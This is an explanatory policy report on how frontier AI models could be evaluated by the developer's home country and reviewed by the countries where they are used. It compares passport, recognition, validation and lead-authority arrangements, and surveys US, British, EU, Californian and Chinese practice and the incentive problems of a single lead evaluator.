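# Home-Country Evaluation and Host-Country Review of AI Models

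## What does it mean for one country to evaluate an AI model for others?

Home-country evaluation divides oversight of an AI model used in many countries. The country where a company develops the model tests it and decides whether the company may release it. The countries where people use the model receive notice of that decision and perhaps a limited right to comment. Finance, aviation and EU product law have long used versions of this approach. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that AI lends itself to the same approach because developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks are global. Having twenty countries each test the same model would be slow and expensive, and not all of them have people who could do it.

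No treaty or law obliges one country to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate anything, and almost every public evaluation body they mapped lacks the power to act on its findings. The EU does place such a duty on developers, but that duty doesn't require the EU to accept anyone else's approval.

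Arrangements are even looser in the developers' home country, the United States, where the testing framework is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The US government had asked developers not to share new models with Britain's testing institute before release, but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even the indicators researchers use to score countries are modest, and a government could satisfy those for cross-border certification without accepting any foreign test of a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts whether a country's accreditation body has joined a general recognition arrangement and whether the country has signed a memorandum or joint statement involving AI.

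### Home and host, testing and approving

A home authority is the public body that evaluates or approves a model in the country where its developer is based. A host authority is the public body responsible for a country where people use the model but the developer did not develop it. The terms come from finance. The *Home State* entry in the rulebook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, defines an investment firm's home as the European state where it has its registered office. The *Host State* entry covers any other state where the firm has a branch or provides services, so a country can be a host even if the firm has no employees there. A country whose residents use a model over the internet would likewise be a host. A registered-office rule is easy to apply, but an AI company with its lawyers in one country and its researchers in another could use it to choose its own regulator.

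Evaluation, certification and licensing are different things a home authority might do, though people often confuse them. Evaluation is testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Certification is a formal decision, based on an evaluation, that the model meets stated requirements, so somebody has to write the requirements and somebody has to answer for the decision. Licensing gives a company legal permission to carry out an activity. IOSCO (2015), the international body of securities regulators, gives the example of Hong Kong, where a corporation needs a licence to deal in securities and breaks the law if it markets that service to the Hong Kong public from abroad without one.

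A country can do any of these without the others. When the British government launched its AI institute in 2023, it limited the institute to evaluation. The government said the aim was not "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the institute would take no responsibility for release decisions. Another country can read the institute's findings, but the institute issues no approval for that country to accept.

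### What the approval is an approval of

An approval has to specify what it covers, which is harder with AI than it sounds. A model consists of parameters, or weights (numbers set during training), and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus the parts that let people use it: an interface, and usually standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, and filters that block some requests and answers. This distinction follows *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), who screened 896 academic papers and found the official definitions confusing. Most of those definitions derive from wording by the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, and that wording became more confusing as the OECD revised it.

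Courts and regulators have already faced this problem. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, for producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model's maker, because their own components had drawn out the behavior. A certificate for the model alone would therefore have been irrelevant. In Italy, by contrast, the problem lay in the underlying model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train that model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may well have remained in the weights.

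The same weights can also do more in one system than in another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that current rules target the trained model, while capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, when a model gets many attempts, reasons for longer or works in a loop with tools and memory. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that can sample repeatedly. The issue is pressing for AI agents. The European Commission expects an agent typically to contain a general-purpose model and to count as a system, since it usually has an interface. An approval that covers only the weights leaves out much of what makes the agent capable. An approval of the whole system is more informative, but the developer can change the system's instructions soon afterward.

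How people access the model matters just as much to a host. If they use it through the developer's servers, the developer keeps the weights and can add filters, monitor for misuse or cut off a country. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once that happens, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. A home authority that approves an open-weight release is therefore deciding for every other country too, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

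### From passport to separate approval

Governments have several ways to treat somebody else's approval, and the main difference is how much the host keeps for itself.

A host country keeps the least control under a passport, which lets a firm approved in its home country operate in others after only notifying them. Under the EU's financial passport, the host gives no further authorization. It has limited means to keep a passport holder out or challenge the home decision, and it often has to raise concerns with the home regulator first. Hosts have some reason to accept this, because the home regulator may approve only what meets rules they all share. In IOSCO's view, regulators that have neither a legal framework or treaty nor closely matched rules must rely mainly on tools other than passports. Frontier AI currently lacks both, so a passport would be difficult to use for it.

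Recognition is one country's acceptance of another's tests or approvals in place of its own. The host country studies the foreign regime in advance, commonly asking whether it achieves similar results instead of comparing rules line by line, and then admits individual products with little or no review. Recognition need not extend to approvals. The EMA, the EU's medicines agency, defines a mutual recognition agreement as one that covers assessments, inspections or reviews, so a country might accept a foreign test report and still decide for itself whether to approve the product. Similar rules don't guarantee recognition either, since two countries could have identical AI laws and each still insist on running its own tests. Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* distinguishes policy interoperability, which is how well the rules match, from institutional interoperability,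 which is whether the institutions' work is aligned closely enough for them to recognize it.

Under validation, the host authority does its own, usually shorter, check of a home approval before that approval takes effect in the host country. Medical device regulators do something similar. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) describes the practice in Singapore. The manufacturer submits summary technical documents and proof of approval from a regulator that Singapore trusts. The device's intended use must be essentially the same as the one that regulator approved. Singapore's agency can ask for more information and makes the final decision. Brazil requires the device itself to be essentially identical to the one approved abroad. A language model that ships with different filters or instructions in each country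 might not meet that requirement.

Under a lead authority with reasoned objections, one authority evaluates the model for every country and circulates a draft decision. A host that disagrees can file a reasoned objection, which is a formal disagreement on limited grounds that the lead authority must answer or send to arbitration. It's arguable whether this gives a host more power than validation, which lets a host refuse the model at home. An objection can change the decision for every country, but a host that loses the arbitration must accept the result. The usual argument for ranking this arrangement higher is that a say in the approval itself matters more than a veto over its local effect. A country that mainly wants to protect its own residents could reasonably rank validation higher.

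Separate national approval is at the far end, with the developer applying in each country as if it were a local firm. Securities regulators call this national treatment, and according to IOSCO's later summary, it gives the host regulator direct oversight. The quality of the home authority makes no formal difference.

These labels can mislead, since one country's "recognition" may involve more checking than another's "validation". Four questions get at the substance of any arrangement:

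1. What exactly does the approval cover?
2. What does the host learn, and when?
3. What effect does the host's comment have?
4. Who can stop use?

| Arrangement | What the approval covers | What the host learns, and when | Effect of the host's comment | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Whatever the home authority approves under shared rules | The fact of the approval, before service begins | None on the approval | Mainly the home authority |
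| Notice and limited comment | The model or system in the developer's filing | A summary, shortly before release | The home authority considers it and may set it aside | The home authority; the host only under its own emergency powers |
| Recognition | Products of a kind the host agreed in advance to accept | A lot about the foreign regime, little about each product | The host can withhold or withdraw recognition | The home authority day to day; the host by withdrawing recognition |
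| Validation | A product essentially the same as the one approved at home | The home approval and technical summary, before local launch | The host can refuse local entry | The host, on its own territory |
| Lead authority with reasoned objections | The version in the draft decision | The draft, before it becomes final | The lead authority must answer or go to arbitration | The lead authority; the host in an emergency |
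| Separate national approval | Whatever the host's law demands | The full application | The host makes the decision itself | The host |

Notice and limited comment gives the host country slightly more say than a passport does. The host can comment before release but can't delay it, and it hasn't vetted the home authority in advance, as it would under recognition. The arrangement also lacks the shared rules that make a passport tolerable, unless the countries write some. If the home authority must answer each comment and an arbitrator can overrule that authority, the comment is no longer limited, and the arrangement has become one of reasoned objections.

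### A model from country A

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A develops a frontier model and keeps the weights to itself. People in countries B and C use the model through the company's servers. B has a capable testing institute with its own researchers and computing power, while C has only a small office of lawyers that acts as its host authority. The three governments have agreed on notice and limited comment.

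The developer first files with A's authority. The filing identifies the exact version of the weights and describes the system's standing instructions, tools, filters, and limit on how long the model may reason before it answers. It also lists the countries where the service will open and includes the company's own test results.

A's authority then runs its evaluation. Its staff might try to get the model to help with a cyberattack, first with the filters on and then with them off. They compare the results with the requirements in A's law and draft a certificate if the model passes. Up to this point, B and C have heard nothing unless the company chose to tell them.

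Next comes the notice, and its value depends on what A puts in it. An article in Tech Policy Press, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a standard summary that would let a foreign regulator judge whether an evaluation meets its own threshold. It would state:

- the model version tested
- the access the evaluators had, from questions and answers only ("black-box") up to the model's internals ("white-box")
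- the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities
- the statistical tests they applied
- the hazards they looked for

Suppose A's notice follows this format and also lists the languages used in the tests. B's institute reads it and notices that A's staff tested the filters only in English. C's office reads the same notice and learns little more than that a test took place.

Both now have, say, thirty days to comment. If the company gives B's institute early access, researchers there can try the filters in B's main language, find that they miss many harmful requests and send A the results. Without early access, they can only point out the gap in testing. C asks how the model will handle questions about its coming election. A's authority replies that elections fall outside the grounds for comment. C raises nothing else, so the file will show no objection from C, even though C was never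 in a position to object.

After considering B's comment, the arrangement lets A's authority require the developer to fix the filters before release, set a deadline for fixing them afterward, or require no fix. A's authority then issues the certificate, and the service opens in all three countries on the same day. If B still thinks the filters are unsafe, it can use a safeguard measure, an emergency restriction on something another country has approved, if its own law allows one. Because the model runs on the company's servers, B can order the company to stop serving its residents. If the company had published the weights, that order would not affect copies already on people's machines.

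B's position would change under the other arrangements. With a passport, it would get the notice but no comment period. With validation, its institute could test the filters before the local launch and keep the service closed until they worked. If B had a right of reasoned objection, A would have to answer the finding or take it to an arbitrator. C's position would hardly change. Under validation, its lawyers would check a certificate they can't assess, and under separate national approval they would receive a full application with nobody to test the model. C needs another country's testers. Medical device regulators do something similar, which IMDRF calls work-sharing. Under one program, a single audit of a manufacturer serves several countries. If B's institute tested for C as well, C would at least have a second opinion from outside the developer's home country.

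## Who tests frontier models today, and what do other countries get to see?

The United States is the home country for most frontier models, and its government tests them before release. But it issues no certificate, and no agreement requires it to notify anyone abroad. Other governments mostly learn what developers publish or agree to show them, although the EU and China can also make demands under their own laws.

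### American testing

The US tests frontier models through two channels. The older one is CAISI, a center in the Commerce Department's standards institute that works through agreements with developers. AI Law Wiki (2026) reported that CAISI reached its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its staff look for national security risks and can work in classified settings.

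The newer channel comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. Its testing provisions cover only hacking ability. Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and choose a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designates models above the threshold as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

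For a developer that takes part, the process has three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order provides for evaluation but not certification. The designation records how capable a model is, but the order sets no standard that the model must meet. A developer could learn that its model is very good at breaking into computers and still release it. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

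The order gives foreign governments no role in the process. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention allies. Giving the designation to the NSA probably makes sharing harder, since results from a classified benchmark can't circulate as freely as a civilian agency's test report. Because Britain has a long intelligence partnership with the United States, it might see results that Brazil never would.

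### A framework nobody outside can read

On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finalized its voluntary AI safety tests, but didn't immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026). A day later, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review what Fortune (2026) called the current draft, so the tests may not have been final. Fortune also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show the details only to a select group of companies.

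Pressure to publish has had little effect. On September 9 a coalition wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public", in a letter released by the American advocacy group ARI (2026). The next day CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and got 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit.

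There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. That argument doesn't apply to the testing procedure. A foreign regulator needs to know how long the government has a model, who reads the results and what happens after a bad result to judge how much to rely on an American test, and disclosing those details would not help attackers.

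### Choosing who gets a model

The US government has also gained influence over who can use new models, which may matter more to other countries than the tests do. Anthropic used to choose which organizations could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on CNBC's reporting, says that by July both partner lists needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle.

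The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagree. Under the executive order, the two sides "collaborate" on the choice, which is milder than approval. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may be legally free to refuse but decide that the consequences of refusing would be too serious.

Early access gives an organization time to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before attackers have a comparable tool. Under the order, officials should help American organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order makes no such provision for a hospital in Portugal. Besides choosing partners, the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US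 review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

### What the companies promised

On September 29 Trump and the heads of several technology companies announced a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) highlights its provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed. Microsoft, which attended the August review of the testing framework, isn't among the six. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

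The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
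| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The test is also narrow for a host country, because a model can do exactly what its designers intended and still break that country's rules on elections, privacy or medical advice. None of the five commitments involves publishing an audit or sending it to another government.

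The task force has been stricter about accidents. On October 9 it said developers must report security incidents involving their models, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports would be useful to a host authority, particularly when the victim of a break-in is one of its country's companies. But these reports go to the American government, which decides whether to share them.

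### Britain loses early access, then gets it back

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest real-world equivalent of country B's testing institute. Leading developers have let it test models before release, always voluntarily. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Britain was therefore the host country best placed to count on seeing American models early.

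On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It hadn't given the institute Mythos 5.1, which its announcement described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the government to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

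A senior administration official told Politico that the US goes first because the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason has some force. If a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and banks run, each extra copy or account gives somebody another chance to steal or misuse the model before those flaws are fixed. It's a weaker reason for keeping out a friendly government's testers, who could find dangers that the American tests miss. The nationality reason would apply to any model, however harmless. It also fits the executive order, which puts the government's 30 days ahead of access for "other trusted partners", so a foreign institute has to wait even when nobody objects to it.

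A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on September 25, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Reuters no immediate comment.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could resume giving Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The Straits Times carried the story a day later, again without an immediate response from the administration or the two companies, so the public account of the reversal comes largely from one newspaper.

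Britain got its permission back, but Washington can withdraw it again. Britain has shown little interest in turning that permission into a right, and in December its business secretary argued against mandatory testing. Even a testing law would have limited effect, because Parliament could keep an untested model off the British market but couldn't make the US government let an American company hand the model over.

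Diplomatic statements don't create such a right either. On September 22, two days before Politico's story, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on AI. Such a statement isn't a treaty, however strongly worded, and a developer doesn't violate it by declining to share a model.

### What the EU can demand

The EU can require companies to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules against the companies that provide these models. The relevant powers are in Articles 91 to 93, and they build on one another.

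Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models), especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code.

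Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with its obligations or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses to provide documents or access, or to make corrections, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

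These powers belong to the Commission, not to the 27 member states. A national authority that is worried about a general-purpose model can ask the Commission to act, but it can't open its own case under these articles. In effect, the member states have pooled their influence as host countries, which gives Estonia far more leverage over a Californian company than it would have alone, provided the Commission shares its concern.

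The main weakness is timing, because developers don't need the AI Office's approval before release, and an evaluation under Article 92 is more likely to follow a launch than to precede it. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so if a developer gives a model only to selected American organizations, the Commission may have no provider to send a demand to, even if the model can find flaws in European software.

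The most dangerous models for cybersecurity have reached users this way, through small groups of partners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company's selected partners did. ENISA probably negotiated that access, since Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give it no power of its own to demand a model. A cybersecurity agency needs early access to protect European systems rather than to check whether a developer has complied with the Act. Three months is a long wait when other organizations are already using the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

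### California's reports and China's filings

The public learns very little from American federal testing, but California requires some disclosure. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

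Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't test the models or approve their release. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

For a country like C, with its small office of lawyers, a published report from California may be the best information available. The developer writes the report, so it isn't an independent evaluation, but a false statement in it can bring a penalty. SB 53 also has a recognition clause that lets California designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to its own, so that a developer that follows the federal standard satisfies the state's. The law has no such clause for foreign standards.

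China comes closer than any of these to separate national approval. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whoever built the model. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this registration comes before launch. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. A 2024 technical standard also required companies building on another developer's foundation model to use one already registered in China, which rules out most foreign models as a base for public services.

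Under the same Chinese standard, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it is supposed to answer. The risks listed in the standard mostly concern what the model writes, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or infringement of people's rights.

Those tests are of limited use to another country. A Chinese registration indicates that a service met Chinese content rules, but it provides very little information about whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore publish open weights for users abroad without completing the filing that a Chinese chatbot needs. A host country that relied on China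 as the home authority might find that nobody had evaluated the model for the risks that concern the host.

### The four questions, applied

The host's position today depends heavily on which country it is:

| Host | What the review covers | What the host learns, and when | Effect of the host's comment | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Models that developers choose to share | Its own test results, before release if access comes in time | The developer may act on it | The developer; Britain only under general laws |
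| EU | General-purpose models on the EU market | Documents on demand, and its own results if it opens an evaluation | The Commission can order corrections | The Commission, within the EU |
| China | Services offered to the public in mainland China | The provider's filing and assessment, before launch | The regulator can refuse registration | The regulator, within China |
| Most other countries | Nothing specific to frontier models | Whatever developers publish | None | The developer; the host only under general laws |

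The United States doesn't approve AI models, so none of these arrangements gives host countries a home-country approval to comment on. Britain's is the closest to the notice-and-comment model, since its testers can send findings to a developer before release. But the findings go to the company rather than to an authority that must answer them, and the testers' access depends on the consent of both the company and the US government. The EU and China have stronger positions because they don't rely on the American tests.

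The table omits one answer to the fourth question. The US government can sometimes stop foreign use of a model on American servers before any host country has a say, as it did when it blocked Anthropic's releases to foreign nationals. But a host country has no procedure for requesting an American order to fix or withdraw a model that is causing harm abroad.

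## What are the arguments for and against a single lead evaluator?

Nobody has tried having one country evaluate a frontier model for all the others, so the arguments come from written proposals, simple arithmetic and the economics of multinational banks. Supporters mostly point to practical savings. Sceptics worry that a home authority will put its own country first, and that a single reviewer will miss faults that others might catch.

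### The practical case

Country C, with its small office of lawyers, can't test a frontier model. Even countries with good institutes might do better to divide the work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that one institute could focus on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, while another measured how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. He thought this might be more efficient than having every institute do a little work on every danger.

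Developers have their own reasons to want fewer tests. As Belfield pointed out, they won't want to arrange access differently for each institute, hand over the same information repeatedly, or wait through rounds of testing that produce the same evidence. If twenty countries tested a model one after another, each taking the 30 days that the American executive order allows, the last would finish about twenty months after the first began. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Testing in parallel would remove most of the delay, but it would give twenty institutions access to an unreleased model at the same time.

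How much that matters for security depends on the kind of testing. If testers only send questions through the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are and an extra tester adds little risk of theft. Testers who study the weights themselves need much deeper access. Their results can also be dangerous, such as a working method of breaking into a hospital's computers. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the level on the research organization RAND's security scale that would probably keep out cybercrime syndicates. A small public institute would probably struggle to do better.

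Some governments might also want access so they can discover technical secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warned that states with weaker AI industries may try to use international institutions this way. They noted that this is believed to have happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

A lead evaluator appeals to countries that can't test models because it would give them quick access. If every country required its own approval, a developer would have little reason to hurry into a small market, and C might wait months for a model or never get it. C can avoid the wait today by having no rules for frontier models, as most countries do. With a lead evaluator, C could open its market just as quickly and have some evidence that somebody had checked the model.

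### Proposals for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail what a home authority might do, adapting the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. The permission would specify the model's details, a timeline, the capabilities the developer expects and the security measures in place. During training, the regulator would monitor the process and list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The experiments would follow training. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a card setting the conditions for legal use, with instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

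Of the difficulties the paper acknowledges, two would matter most to a foreign government relying on that card. Somebody has to write a complete list of requirements for safe release and devise reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. The paper's evidence for the aviation process is also domestic. It counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, a figure that would not include a foreign airline's crash abroad in an FAA-approved aircraft. A home authority for AI could likewise have an excellent record because harm abroad wasn't counted.

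Other countries would also have to decide whether to trust the regulator that issued the card. Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would judge this for all of them. It would certify countries and leave companies and models to the home regulators. To qualify, a country would have to write the organization's minimum standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Technical secrets could stay in the country because the home regulator would still deal with the companies.

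The standards might require licences for large training projects, the companies that run them and big data centers. Trager and colleagues used an illustrative threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a training project, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The organization could monitor companies directly as a service to countries that lack staff.

Members would enforce the agreement by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each member would prefer to leave to others. With the bans already in every member's law, the punishment would apply unless a government acted to stop it.

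Trager and colleagues recognized that if one important country left, others could follow, which could weaken or destroy the arrangement. The United States is the obvious problem, because banning AI from an uncertified United States would cut members off from many of the best models. The threat of a ban would therefore probably work best against the least important countries.

Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modeled more closely on the IAEA. It would monitor companies and data centers as well as national rules, and might eventually send inspectors. It would also set safety standards and help countries share the technology's benefits. Only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. He thought the agency differed from Trager and colleagues' scheme only in degree, since either organization could do some of the other's work.

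Critics of the nuclear comparison had objected that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield replied that testing would produce evidence about the danger and that the IAEA is successful by most assessments. He also argued that inspection is feasible because training a frontier model takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, but acknowledged that this case would weaken if developers learned to train with much less computation or across many sites. Inspecting training also misses the capability that, as Ansari argued, models gain afterward. Belfield expected testing institutes to share their results with partners, at least confidentially, but the American request in September 2026 to keep new models from Britain's institute shows how easily a home government can interfere.

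Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made a more modest proposal about what a host country could do alone. Their paper, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, reported on an expert meeting about a law that the British government was then drafting. They advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where possible, but to keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. Their proposal amounts to recognition with a safeguard measure. It needs an international system of evaluators, which they conceded no state can create alone. Two years later, the United States still issues no approval that Britain could rely on.

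### A home authority's incentives

All the proposals except *Certified Safe*, which is a plan for the United States, put some outside check on the home authority. A simple calculation shows why the authority might need one. Suppose it weighs a model's benefits at home against its expected harms at home and ignores those abroad. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, and all amounts are in the same unit.

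| Model | Home benefit | Home harm | Host benefit | Host harm | Home authority's decision | Total effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10 | 4 | 5 | 14 | Approves | −3 |
| Medical model | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | Refuses | +4 |

The chatbot might earn its developer large profits at home while helping fraudsters abroad, where its filters work badly in the local language. The home authority sees a gain of 6 and approves the chatbot, although the host loses 9. The medical model might add little at home, where there are plenty of doctors. The home authority sees a loss of 1 and refuses the model, although the host would gain 5.

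Selling a model abroad doesn't distort the decision by itself. The distortion comes from a mismatch between the home country's share of the benefit and its share of the harm. The home authority approves a model when:

total benefit ÷ total harm > home share of harm ÷ home share of benefit

An authority that counted everybody equally would approve a model when its total benefit was greater than its total harm. The home country gets 67% of the chatbot's benefit and 22% of the harm, so the home authority approves even if the total benefit is only a little over a third of the total harm. For the medical model, the home country gets 20% of the benefit and 50% of the harm, so the home authority approves only if the total benefit is more than two and a half times the total harm.

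A right to comment gives the host limited help. The host can report that it expects harm of 14, but a home authority that gives foreign harm no weight will still approve the chatbot. It would refuse only if it counted more than two-thirds of the host's net loss. Comments could more easily change the decision on the medical model, which the authority would approve if it counted just over a fifth of the host's net gain. Comments can change a decision when the home authority lacks information and cares somewhat about the effect on the host.

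A veto would let the host stop the chatbot, but it couldn't make the home authority release the medical model. It would also cause a new kind of mistake. If a third model brought the home country a net gain of 6 and the host a net loss of 1, the host would block it, and the two countries would miss out on a combined net gain of 5.

Payments could in principle solve all of this. The host would be better off paying the home country 7 to refuse the chatbot than losing 9. But if nine host countries each expected to lose 1, none would pay 7 alone, and each would have a reason to wait for the others to pay.

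### What economists learned from banks

Bank supervisors face a similar problem when they decide whether to close a weak bank that also operates abroad. Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, modeled the choice. A bank invests 1. With probability *p* the investment succeeds and returns *R*, which is more than 1. Otherwise it returns nothing and the bank's failure costs the wider economy *c*. A supervisor who closes the bank early recovers the original 1. Keeping it open is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, so a supervisor who counts everybody should close the bank when *p* falls below:

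(1 + *c*) ÷ (*R* + *c*)

A national supervisor counts only the domestic part of each gain and loss. Shareholders gain most from keeping a weak bank open, because they collect the profits if it recovers while depositors and the wider economy bear much of the loss if it doesn't. Foreign shareholders therefore make the supervisor stricter, since some of those profits go abroad. Foreign depositors and borrowers make it more lenient. If foreigners have the same share of the deposits, borrowing and ownership, these effects cancel out and the supervisor makes the right decision.

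The bias can be large. In Beck and colleagues' numerical example, the supervisor of a purely domestic bank tolerates a failure risk of about 5.4% before stepping in. It tolerates 7.5% if half of the deposits are abroad, but only 2.8% if half of the shares are. An AI company with most of its shareholders at home and most of its users abroad resembles the bank with foreign deposits, which the supervisor treats more leniently.

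Beck and colleagues tested the prediction on 55 banks in 15 countries where authorities intervened between 2007 and 2009. They judged how long each supervisor had waited by what it cost, three days before the intervention, to insure against the bank's default. A higher cost meant that the bank had become weaker before the supervisor acted. The cost was roughly 0.8% to 1% lower for each additional percentage point of foreign ownership, and roughly 0.8% to 1.3% higher for each additional point of foreign deposits or assets.

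The simple correlations weren't statistically significant, and the pattern became clear only with controls for the bank's size and other differences. That is reasonable evidence of a bias, though it comes from one crisis and a small sample.

The same model also gives a reason for caution about letting host countries decide. When a foreign bank sets up a subsidiary (a separate local company), the host supervisor tends to be too strict because it protects local depositors and borrowers while the profits go to the parent abroad. A host authority reviewing a foreign AI model might be too strict for the same reason, although its residents would still benefit from using the model.

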